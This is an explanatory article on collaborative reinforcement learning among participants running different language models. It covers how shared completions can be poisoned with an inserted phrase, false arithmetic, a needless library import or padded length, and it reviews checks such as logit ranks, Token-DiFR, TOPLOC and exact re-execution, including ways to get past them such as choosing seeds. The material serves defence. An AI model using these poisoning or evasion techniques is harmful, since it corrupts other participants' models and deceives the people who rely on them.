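# Telling improbable or irreproducible outputs from malicious ones when participants run different models

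## How do participants with different models train together, and how can one mislead the others?

In decentralised reinforcement learning, several parties, called *participants*, train language models together. Each participant runs its own model on its own hardware, uses it to answer questions, shares the answers and trains on those of the others. The full text a model produces in answer to one prompt is a *completion*. The method suits people who have no large cluster of chips, because participants exchange only text. Most other forms of distributed training exchange numerical updates, which for a large model amount to a great deal of data.

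A participant can also submit text meant to spoil the other models, so the receivers have to decide what to train on. If everyone runs the same model, a receiver can check whether that model could have produced the text. If the models differ, this check can't clearly separate honest text from malicious text, because honest text from another model also looks strange. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) notes that an "improbable (or irreproducible) completion isn't necessarily malicious". Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, a company that runs an open network for this kind of training.

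### Improbable, irreproducible and malicious

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to any input. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the completion ends. Users often restrict the draw, for example to the k most probable tokens, which is called *top-k* sampling. With k = 10, the eleventh most probable token can never be drawn. The *seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. A second run produces exactly the same completion if it uses the same weights, settings and seed, and if the arithmetic gives identical results on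 both machines.

The *log-likelihood* of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the text's tokens. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer has probability 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. Any long text has a low log-likelihood, so "improbable" has to mean improbable by comparison. For example, two hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

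A completion is *improbable* when its log-likelihood under the *reference model* (the model a verifier uses to score or regenerate it) is much lower than is usual for that model's own completions of similar length. It is *irreproducible* when the verifier reruns the prompt with its own model and settings and does not get exactly the same text. It is *malicious* when somebody submitted it to harm or mislead other participants, however probable or reproducible it is.

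An output can be improbable, irreproducible or malicious without being either of the other two. Suppose that all participants run the same model. Anna's sampler happens to draw several rare words in a row, so her completion is improbable, but it is harmless and a verifier who has the seed can regenerate it exactly. Ben submits an ordinary answer and has not kept the seed. A rerun gives different but equally ordinary wording, so his completion is irreproducible but harmless. Carl wants to waste the other models' computing time, so he passes on a needlessly long answer along with its seed. His completion is malicious, although the shared model did produce it and it is both probable and reproducible.

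### How GRPO learns from a group of completions

These systems usually train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score is normally a *verifiable reward*, meaning that a fixed rule computes it. In the maths experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, the rule gives 1 if the correct answer appears between the tags that mark the final answer, and 0 otherwise. In their coding experiments, the rule runs the model's program and compares its output with the correct answer.

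One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The model samples a group of G completions of the same prompt.
2. The rule gives each completion i a reward R_i.
3. The training program converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the completion did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

4. The program changes the weights so that the tokens of completions with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of completions with a negative advantage become less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

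Here R̄ and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero when all rewards are equal.

If one of four completions for the prompt "A ticket costs 6 dollars. What do 4 tickets cost?" gives the correct answer, 24, and the other three do not, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct completion has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. With three correct completions and one wrong one, each correct completion has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has about −1.73. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

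A rare success therefore carries more weight than a common one, which is useful early in training, when the model gets most answers wrong. This is also why Blagoev and colleagues reject filtering out completions with outlying rewards. A model that is still learning the task needs those few lucky answers to improve.

The weakness lies in step 4. The update is a sum over all tokens of all completions,

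$$u = \sum_i \sum_t A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,<t})$$

where a_{i,t} is the t-th token of completion i, x is the prompt, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the weights θ to make that token more probable in its place. The factor A_i has no index t. It is a single number for the whole completion. (Blagoev and colleagues also divide by the length of the completion, which changes the size of every token's share but keeps the shares within one completion equal.) If the correct answer about the tickets happens to open with "The weather is fine today", those words receive the factor 1.73 just as the number 24 does, although the reward rule looks only at the number.

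*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that when the reward depends only on the outcome, every token position in a completion has the same advantage. When a completion succeeds, the update therefore reinforces preamble and filler as much as the one step that led to the answer. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) gives the opposite example of a completion whose reasoning is correct for most of its length and then goes wrong, where the update penalises the correct steps as heavily as the mistake.

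In ordinary training much of this should average out, because filler appears in good and bad completions alike, but it does not average out for a phrase that appears only in completions with high rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several proposed methods for assigning credit more finely, including some that give each segment or subproblem in a completion its own advantage. Blagoev and colleagues doubt that rewards for single steps would solve this problem. They argue that such rewards check for certain features in a simplified view of the solution and do not evaluate the meaning of every word.

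### Sharing completions across a swarm

Basic GRPO trains a model on its own completions. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025), from another Gensyn team, extends it to use other participants' completions as well, with a method called Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO). In each round, a participant picks a batch of questions, samples completions, and broadcasts some or all of them as plain text, along with the questions, the correct answers and a description of how to check completions. It then builds a training set from its own completions and those of others, scores them all with its own reward rule, and runs an ordinary update such as GRPO.

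The receiver cuts another participant's completion into its own model's tokens and computes that model's probabilities for them, as if the model had written the text, "regardless of how unlikely" that would have been. The broadcast includes neither the weights of the *generator*, the model that produced the completion, nor the probabilities that the generator gave to its tokens. Participants can therefore use any model, and Amico and colleagues remark that in principle even a human could supply the answers. For the same reason, a participant's only built-in protection is its choice of which completions to train on. In the controlled experiment, participants discarded completions with zero advantage and drew at random from the rest.

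For that experiment, Amico and colleagues used eight small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters each. The questions came from ReasoningGYM, a program that generates puzzles and automatic checkers for them, and covered nine kinds of task, such as arithmetic, propositional logic and converting numbers between bases. The models trained for 2,000 rounds with eight completions per question. In every configuration, each participant trained on completions for eight questions per round, and only the share from other participants varied.

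| Local / external samples per round | Cumulative reward, all participants and rounds |
|---|---|
| 8 / 0 (no sharing) | 561.79 |
| 6 / 2 | 854.43 |
| 4 / 4 | 1093.31 |
| 2 / 6 | 945.87 |

An even mix of a participant's own samples and external ones brought 94% more reward than training alone. Some of that gain may come from selection, since participants who shared could discard uninformative completions from the pool, while those training alone had no such pool. With six external samples out of eight, rewards rose and fell sharply during training. Amico and colleagues suggest this happened because worse models' answers hurt good models, and because the pool deteriorated as everyone drew heavily on it and contributed little.

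The experiment began with an extra reward for correct formatting, but the team soon removed it because the correct format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. Participants apparently pick up habits of presentation from each other's answers, which is harmless when the habits are useful.

All eight models had the same architecture and size, so these figures do not show how well the method works between different kinds of model. An open demonstration, in which thousands of volunteers ran various models on their own machines, came closer to testing this. Amico and colleagues compared models trained in the swarm with counterparts trained in isolation. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm after about 175 rounds, while the stronger Qwen3 with 0.6 billion did about equally well either way. Participants sampled from the pool without any filter,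 and the team suspects that better selection would have helped the stronger models too.

### Degrees of difference between models

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of difference between models, from mildest to greatest. In heterogeneous state, two models have the same architecture and number of weights, but the weights have different values, as with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which went through different post-training. In heterogeneous size, the models belong to one family but have different numbers of weights, as with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. In heterogeneous model, the architectures differ, as with Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct.

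Models from different families may also have different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. The receiver then has to split the text again with its own tokenizer, and its token probabilities no longer correspond one to one with the generator's. Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen and Llama tokenizers differed by only 4% in the number of tokens on reasoning texts of about 700 tokens from a set of maths problems.

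Their definitions refer to the start of joint training, but models can also diverge later. In SAPO, each participant draws its own training set, so even participants that start with identical weights soon have different ones. Blagoev and colleagues therefore classify SAPO as *heterogeneous*. In the systems they call *homogeneous*, such as LlamaRL and INTELLECT-2, all participants have identical weights.

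Training on another model's completions can make a model worse even when no participant is malicious, so a decline alone doesn't show that someone has attacked it. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues let pairs of models train on each other's completions without the corrections they propose for differences between models. Qwen3-4B's average score on seven maths benchmarks fell from 0.635 to 0.583, whereas training alone with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, raised it to 0.684. Its partner, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fell from 0.789 to 0.691. Other pairs did better. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for example, rose from 0.338 to 0.425 with uncorrected sharing, though it reached 0.467 when trained alone.

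### Four kinds of poisoned completion

Blagoev and colleagues assume that some participants are dishonest and work together, and that they can influence the others only through the completions they submit. Like all participants, the dishonest ones know the reward rule and the correct answers, and they also have access to worked solutions. They want to change how the other models behave without lowering those models' scores under the reward rule.

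How participants divide the work affects what an attacker can do. In *horizontal* training, everyone answers the same prompts, and each participant contributes part of the group of completions for each prompt. In *vertical* training, each participant chooses its own prompts and contributes whole groups. The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, with 32 prompts per round and 12 completions per prompt. The malicious participant therefore supplied 25% of the completions in both cases, either 3 of the 12 in every group (horizontal) or all 12 for 8 of the 32 prompts (vertical).

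The honest participants trained for 100 iterations. They used either Qwen2.5-1.5B on school-level word problems or Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on maths problems to be solved in Python. Blagoev and colleagues ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. They also tested two defences, a *logit check* for participants with identical weights and a *judge model* for the rest, but the results below are for training without either.

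| Kind of poisoning | What the completion looks like | Rule it satisfies | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | A sound solution with "All hail to the thief" in its reasoning | Correct final answer | Almost 100% of completions contain the phrase by iteration 40 |
| False equation | Reasoning in which 2 and 2 make 5 | Correct final answer | About 90% success |
| Unneeded library import | A working program that loads an extra library for basic arithmetic | Correct program output | Over 50% success |
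| Excessive length | A correct solution, much longer than necessary | Correct final answer | Completions more than double in length |

The percentages are not all calculated the same way. For the false equation, Blagoev and colleagues left out completions that never add or multiply 2 and 2, since these can't show whether the attack worked. They counted the remaining tenth as failed attacks, but some of these completions also contained a wrong result, such as 2 + 2 = 3. On held-out questions that call for this sum, the honest models gave markedly fewer correct answers than before.

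The library import had the lowest rate, partly because many problems needed none of the four operations the library offered. Some honest models called functions it did not contain. The library's arithmetic is less of a danger than its owner, who could change what the library does after people start using the trained model.

A drop in the honest models' rewards during training is a clearer warning of some attacks than of others. Their rewards fell significantly with the library import and slightly with the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that horizontal sharing may have caused the drops, since both experiments used it, but say they have no strong evidence for this.

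The attacker also has less influence when the other participants' completions are better. In the ticket example, a poisoned completion has an advantage of 1.73 if it is the only correct one of four, 0.58 if two of the others are also correct, and zero if all are correct. Calculations by Blagoev and colleagues show the same tendency in groups of twelve, though the attack still had a strong effect when honest completions received an average reward of 0.4. In tests with the larger Qwen2.5-3B, success rates still passed 50% within 20 iterations, but most of the attacks took longer to work than on the smaller model. The exception was the excessive-length attack, which affected the larger model much more.

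Excessive length is also the hardest of the four to tell from honest work. The overlong completions came from the trained model and were correct, so they are malicious but not improbable, like Carl's. A false equation can be fairly probable too, since a small model may well rank 5 among the more likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". The irrelevant phrase, by contrast, was improbable, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

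Honest participants can spread poisoned text after someone else introduces it. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a summary on the company's blog, describes how they began to reproduce the poisoned phrase in their own completions. (The summary puts near-complete spread at 20 rounds, earlier than the 40 iterations in the paper.) A receiver may then get a poisoned completion from someone who doesn't know it is poisoned. This completion can do the same harm as the original, but it is not malicious, and by then the sender's own model may well assign the phrase a high probability.

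## What can be checked when everyone runs the same model?

If all participants have identical weights, a receiver can compute the same token probabilities as the sender and compare the submitted text with them. The simplest check needs only the text and the sampling settings. Checks that also use the seed accept far fewer texts. Other checks use a record of the sender's internal computations to test whether the same model processed the text.

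### The logit check

A *logit* is the raw score a model computes for a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Blagoev and colleagues propose the following check.

1. The receiver runs the prompt and the completion through its own model in one *forward pass*. This gives the model's logits at every position of the completion.
2. At each position, the receiver ranks all possible tokens and finds the rank of the token that the sender submitted.
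3. If every submitted token is in the top 50, the receiver accepts the completion. A single token outside the top 50 is enough to reject it.

The check takes fairly little computing time, because a model writes text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of processing finished text at three to five times that of writing it.

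The check tests a weak hypothesis, that this model with these sampling settings could have produced this text. If it permits the 50 most likely tokens at each position, about 10³⁴⁰ different 200-token texts would pass. One of these texts consists entirely of 50th-ranked tokens, and the model would practically never write it. The limit also has to match the sampler, because honest participants who sample without a cut-off will occasionally draw a token ranked below 50th and fail.

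In the paper's November 2025 version, the check caught 100% of the poisoned completions with the inserted phrase and 21.5% of those with the false equation, averaged over 20 iterations. The later version shows curves over the course of training instead of catch rates. In that version, the check stops the phrase and the unneeded library import, but not the false equation or excessive length.

The phrase "All hail to the thief" is easy to catch because one unlikely token is enough to fail the check. The name of an unfamiliar library presumably fails for the same reason.

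In a false equation, often the only wrong token is the 5 after "2 + 2 =". A rank limit of 50 can include all ten digits, so the 5 can easily pass. The later steps follow correctly from the 5, so they look ordinary. A stricter limit would catch more of these completions but also reject honest ones whenever the sampler drew a lower-ranked token. The check will probably also get weaker as the attack proceeds, since every poisoned completion that passes trains the shared model to give the 5 a higher probability.

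The check can't detect overlong solutions, because the model itself generated them. The problem is their total length, which a test of single tokens doesn't measure.

### Why identical weights can give different text

If the sender discloses the seed, the receiver could rerun the prompt and require identical text, which would leave an attacker very little room to alter the output. But two runs by honest participants often differ even with the same weights, settings and seed.

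The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps four significant digits. Then (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each sum is rounded down, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Language models often calculate in *bf16*, a 16-bit number format that is precise to only two or three decimal digits.

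Karvonen and colleagues list several things that can change the order of calculations: the type of graphics chip (GPU), the software version, how several chips divide the work, and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests a machine processes together. Another user's request can therefore change the answer to yours. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the other requests in the batch can affect which parts process a token. Calculating with fewer bits causes even larger differences.

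Most of these differences are too small to change the output. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the model Qwen3-235B on the same prompt 1,000 times, always selecting the most probable token. The runs still produced 80 different texts.

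They also measured how often a verifier would have chosen the same token as the original run. They generated text with a known seed on various honest set-ups, then had the verifier process it in one pass. The verifier based each choice on the submitted text up to that point, so one mismatch did not cause later ones.

| Model | Tokens that matched in honest runs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% on every set-up |
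| Qwen3-8B | 99% on every set-up |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Nearly 100% on the same set-up, 97–98% on most others, 95% with different software |

Even if each token has a 99% chance of matching, exactly regenerating a long text is unlikely. If mismatches occur independently, only about 5% of 300-token completions would be identical. An irreproducible completion is therefore normal even when everyone runs the same model, unless the participants take steps to make the arithmetic reproducible.

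Rounding can affect the logit check too. The samplers in these tests allowed only the top 50 tokens and, among those, only the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability (*top-p* sampling with p = 0.95). For the two 8B models, about 0.05% of honestly sampled tokens fell outside the set the verifier allowed. If these tokens occur independently, a rule that requires every token to be in the set would reject about 14% of honest 300-token completions. A plain top-50 test should reject fewer, because the 95% limit usually excludes many more tokens.

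### Token-DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

Most of the other checks come from a different problem, which is that a company serving an open model to paying customers could secretly run a compressed version to save money. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference) to detect this. The method uses the seed but tolerates small numerical differences.

It relies on a common way of sampling called the *Gumbel-max trick*. The sampler uses the seed to generate a random number g_i for each possible token i, adds it to the token's logit ℓ_i, and picks the token with the highest total:

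$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice. Anyone with the seed can generate the same random numbers, so the only remaining uncertainty is in the logits. The verifier runs the text through its model once, computes z for all tokens at each position, and measures how far the submitted token t* fell short of the winner:

$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}$$

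δ is zero when the submitted token is the verifier's own choice, and small when rounding has changed the choice between nearly tied tokens. The verifier caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which it sets using honest runs on trusted machines.

Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" the token 4 has a logit of 6 and the token 5 has a logit of 3, and that no other token matters. With T = 1, the model writes 5 about once in 21 times, so the logit check has to accept a 5. But if the seed adds 0.2 to the logit of 4 and 0.9 to the logit of 5, the totals are 6.2 and 3.9. The sampler should then have written 4, and a submitted 5 has a δ of 2.3.

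This seems to answer the false equation, but Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings and compressed models, not poisoned completions. *Quantisation* means storing numbers with fewer bits, and the *KV cache* holds a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. Their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, were as follows.

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
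|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 / 0.9976 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.9776 / 0.7915 | 0.9993 / 0.9768 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 |
| KV cache quantised to 8 bits | 0.8317 / 0.5372 | 0.9218 / 0.5866 | 0.9786 / 0.7177 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 / 0.4994 | 0.5561 / 0.4977 | 0.6235 / 0.4975 | 0.7688 / 0.4975 |

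The first number in each cell is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen deviant batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the corresponding measure when the verifier must wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The second number matters more to a receiver who doesn't want to lose honest work. For 4-bit weights and 300 tokens it is 0.9768, below the headline figure of more than 0.999. When the provider and verifier used the same kind of chip, software and division of work, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

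The sender has to reveal its seed and sampling procedure but needs no extra computation or data. A verifier without the seed can use the average log-likelihood instead, but this takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect some deviations, such as quantisation. The log-likelihood test is also easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average log-likelihood matched the original's. The test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

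A poisoned completion is harder to detect than a quantised model because it may contain only one wrong token. A single δ of 2.3 raises the average over 300 tokens by less than 0.008, whereas 4-bit quantisation produced averages of about 0.04 to 0.05. The cap that works best for detecting quantisation would reduce that token's effect further. The receiver could look for single large values instead, but with the two 8B models, δ exceeded roughly 2 about once in 10,000 honest tokens. Rejecting every completion with such a token would discard up to 3% of honest 300-token completions, in addition to those with a token outside the verifier's permitted set.

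The experiment closest to poisoning simulated a faulty sampler, which picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32, ignoring their logits. Token-DiFR detected this with a modest number of tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average failed to detect the top-2 fault, but an average that counted only the most extreme values detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, or about 33 completions of 300 tokens each. This could expose a participant who poisons many completions, but would not show which ones are poisoned.

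### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the internal computation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers from inside the model instead of sampled tokens. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. The last layer's list, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, determines the next token's logits. Two models rarely produce the same list, so it can serve as a fingerprint of the model.

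Sending all the activations would take too much space, so every 32 tokens the sender records only the 128 largest and their positions in the list. It encodes them as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. The receiver runs the text through its own model in one pass, finds the 128 largest activations and compares them with the sender's.

The largest activations are useful because rounding disturbs them least. Across 2,000 test prompts, the *exponent*, the part of a stored number that gives its order of magnitude, matched for 99.5% of the top 128 values but only 91.5% of all 4,096. For bf16, the receiver allows up to 38 mismatched exponents among the 128 values. Where the exponents match, it also compares the *mantissas*, which hold the digits. The differences between mantissas must have a mean of at most 10 units and a median of at most 8, on a scale of 128.

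Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents across several GPU types, ways of dividing the work and software implementations. Runs that used a different model had at least 125, and runs with hidden instructions added to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, had at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false acceptances or false rejections. This perfect score is partly a result of fitting, because they chose the thresholds after examining error statistics from the same experiments, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

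The margin is much smaller for less drastic changes. Ong and colleagues found that 8-bit and 16-bit calculations may be reliably distinguishable only if sender and receiver use the same hardware and software. They did not test compressed KV caches, and they expect slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues, who offer a competing method called Activation-DiFR, say TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect quantisation. Activation-DiFR compresses the activations by random projection and needs 25 to 75% less data for the same accuracy. With two tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.9854 under the 1% limit on false alarms.

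TOPLOC takes little time. On Llama 2 13B, Ong and colleagues measured 0.26 milliseconds per token for the sender and 81 milliseconds for validation. They compare this with zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof of the computation but takes 986 seconds to create the proof and 803 seconds to check it.

For participants who fear poisoning, the main problem is that TOPLOC doesn't check sampling. An attacker can write "All hail to the thief" by hand, run the text through the shared model and record the activations. The fingerprint will be valid because the shared model did process this text. Karvonen and colleagues make the same objection to all checks of this type, which they say establish "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". TOPLOC alone would therefore miss this phrase, although the simple logit check always catches it.

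### Combining checks in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, where most of TOPLOC's developers work, combined the method with other checks when training a 32-billion-parameter model on completions from volunteers (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Trusted machines updated the weights and sent them to the volunteers, who only generated text.

Volunteers attach a TOPLOC fingerprint to every completion, and a trusted validator checks it. Two further tests cover sampling, which TOPLOC does not check. The first is meant to stop volunteers from saving effort by cutting answers short. A completion must either reach the maximum length or end with the token that marks the end of a text. In the second case, the model must give that token a probability above 0.1 at that point.

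For the second test, the validator looks at the probabilities the model gives to the chosen tokens. With honest sampling, most lie near 1 and the rest tail off towards 0. If a smaller model wrote the text and the volunteer used the large one only to make the fingerprint, a second cluster appears near 0. Jaghouar and colleagues designed the test to catch a substituted model, but a few words inserted into a long completion might not produce a visible cluster.

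The remaining tests are called sanity checks. Reported rewards and advantages must lie within set bounds, and files must have the correct format. Volunteers also can't choose their questions. A fixed formula selects them using the volunteer's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, and the validator repeats the calculation. This rule is meant to stop people from picking easy questions, and it would also hinder the false-equation attack, in which the attacker chose questions that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

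A completion that runs to the maximum length is valid, so none of these tests rejects a completion for being too long. The reward discourages excessive length instead. Each prompt specifies a target length, and the reward falls by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. A correct answer that is 2,000 tokens over the target earns 0.4 instead of 1.

Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Validation typically took less than a minute, partly because the validators checked only a random selection of submissions. Jaghouar and colleagues say validation was up to 100 times faster than generation, while Karvonen and colleagues say a forward pass is three to five times faster. Jaghouar and colleagues give no error rates in their description of the checks, though a volunteer whose file is wrongly rejected would lose a deposit and have to leave the group.

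Participants also have to run the same version of the model. Sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average, so volunteers worked with weights that were at least two training steps old. The servers kept the last five versions, and the system normally rejected or discarded completions from outdated versions, so a slow volunteer could lose honest work.

### Exact re-execution

The strictest approach is to remove the numerical differences so that no tolerance is needed. Karvonen and colleagues note that much of the variation disappears when special software adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, as long as the model, program and hardware stay the same.

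Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, build a commercial system on this principle. It works as follows.

1. The customer signs a request that specifies the model, the software package, the GPU type, the driver version, the sampling settings, the seed and the prompt.
2. An operator, who has put down a deposit, runs the model and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and output with a signed receipt.
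3. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A randomly chosen committee then reruns the request in protected hardware and compares the outputs byte by byte.
4. If at least two thirds of the committee get exactly the operator's output, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses money and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

The system allows no numerical differences, and a single changed character counts as a failure. According to Alves and colleagues, normal operation adds little overhead to running the model because full reruns happen only after a challenge. However, the committee must use the GPU type named in the request. Honest operators are safe from false rejection only if the software gives identical results on every run, which Alves and colleagues list as a security assumption. They also assume that verifiers who control at least two thirds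 of the deposits behave honestly.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest exact re-execution to address the weakness of the logit check. They refer to Verde, a verification system that Arun and colleagues published in 2025. Its *reproducible operators* carry out floating-point calculations in a fixed order on different kinds of hardware. If participants used these operators with identical models and a public seed, a receiver could regenerate each completion and reject any that had been altered. Blagoev and colleagues did not implement this, so they have no measurements of its error rate or computational overhead. The standard libraries for training models do not provide this reproducibility by default.

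### What a pass or a failure establishes

A participant running identical weights can still fail a strict check because of an innocent difference in settings. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Three, Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra, deviated more from the reference than the other two. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of a different set-up and make no claim about quality.

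Each check, when passed, shows something different about where the text came from. Passing a logit check shows that the shared model could have written the text. A valid TOPLOC fingerprint shows that the model, or one very close to it, processed the text. Exact re-execution shows that the model produces this text from the stated prompt, settings and seed. This rules out later editing but does not show why the sender submitted the text.

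An attacker may also be able to choose the seed. Suppose the shared model writes 2 + 2 = 5 in one of every hundred completions. The attacker can generate completions with different seeds until this mistake appears, which takes a hundred attempts on average, and submit that completion if its final answer earns the reward. Because the shared model did generate the completion, it passes a byte-by-byte comparison. The attacker can also generate many correct answers and submit the longest. A rule that fixed the sampling seed in advance, much as INTELLECT-2 fixes the choice of questions, would make this harder.

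Passing these checks also doesn't guarantee that the model itself is uncorrupted. If the shared model has already learned the false equation, honest participants will submit it with the correct seed and a valid fingerprint, and it will pass every check on the text's origin.

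## How improbable do honest outputs look to a different model?

A receiver running a different model from the sender can still compute the log-likelihood of a submitted text under its own model. An honest completion will on average score lower there than under the model that produced it, because the two models give different probabilities to the same tokens. This gap grows with the length of the text, so a tiny difference per token becomes very large over a full answer.

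### Entropy and divergence

Let q(x) be the probability that the generator gives to a text x, and p(x) the probability that the reference model gives to it. The *entropy* of q measures how unpredictable the generator's output is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_x q(x) \log q(x)$$

This is the average log-likelihood of the generator's texts under the generator itself, with the sign reversed. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how much the reference model's probabilities differ from the generator's, on texts that the generator writes:

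$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero if the two models give the same probability to every text, and positive otherwise. For any single text, log p(x) equals log q(x) minus log(q(x)/p(x)). Averaging both sides over texts sampled from q gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

An honest text therefore loses KL(q‖p) on average, compared with its score under its own generator.

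Suppose that two models are about to begin a sentence and have only three words to choose from.

| | So | Thus | Hence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's probability q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reference model's probability p | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| log p | −1.204 | −0.511 | −2.303 |

The generator's entropy is 0.898, so its words have an average log-likelihood of −0.898 under its own probabilities. Under the reference model, the average is 0.6 × (−1.204) + 0.3 × (−0.511) + 0.1 × (−2.303), or −1.106. The difference is 0.208, which is also what the formula for the divergence gives: 0.6 log 2 + 0.3 log ½ + 0.1 log 1. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

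For a longer text, the divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, given the text so far. If each of 200 tokens were a choice like this one, the total would be about 41.6 nats, and a typical honest text would be roughly 10¹⁸ times less probable under the reference model than under its generator. The reference model's own 200-token texts would have an average log-probability of −179.6 nats under that model, with a standard deviation of about 8. The generator's texts would average −221.2 nats under the reference model, about five standard deviations lower, even though both models choose among the same three harmless words.

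In practice, a receiver would compare the submitted text with its own model's completions, whose average log-likelihood is −H(p). The submitted text's average falls below this by H(q) − H(p) + KL(q‖p). In the example the two entropies are equal, so only the divergence remains. But if the generator always wrote "Thus", its entropy would be zero and its text would score −0.511 per token, above the −0.898 average for the reference model's own text. An honest participant who samples at a low temperature may therefore submit text that looks more probable than the reference model's own. A receiver who has only the text can compute log p but can't tell how much of a low score comes from the generator's entropy and how much from the difference between the models.

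The divergence is infinite if the generator can produce an output that has zero probability under the reference model. This happens easily when the reference model's sampler keeps only the most likely tokens, such as the top 50.

### Measured gaps between models

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on each other's answers to maths problems. They used the *importance ratio*, which is the probability of a completion under the learner divided by its probability under the generator. Because this number becomes extremely small for long texts, they converted it into an average per token:

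$$s = \frac{p(y)^{1/L_p}}{q(y)^{1/L_q}}$$

Here y is the completion, and L_p and L_q are its lengths in the learner's and the generator's tokens. If the lengths are equal, the average of log s is the negative of the divergence per token. The results with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the learner were as follows.

| Source of the completions | Mean ratio | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base itself | 1.00002 | 0.99960 | 1.00020 | 0.00060 |
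| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89550 | 0.86198 | 0.93615 | 0.07417 |

The lowest and highest values are averages over single training steps. Individual completions presumably varied more.

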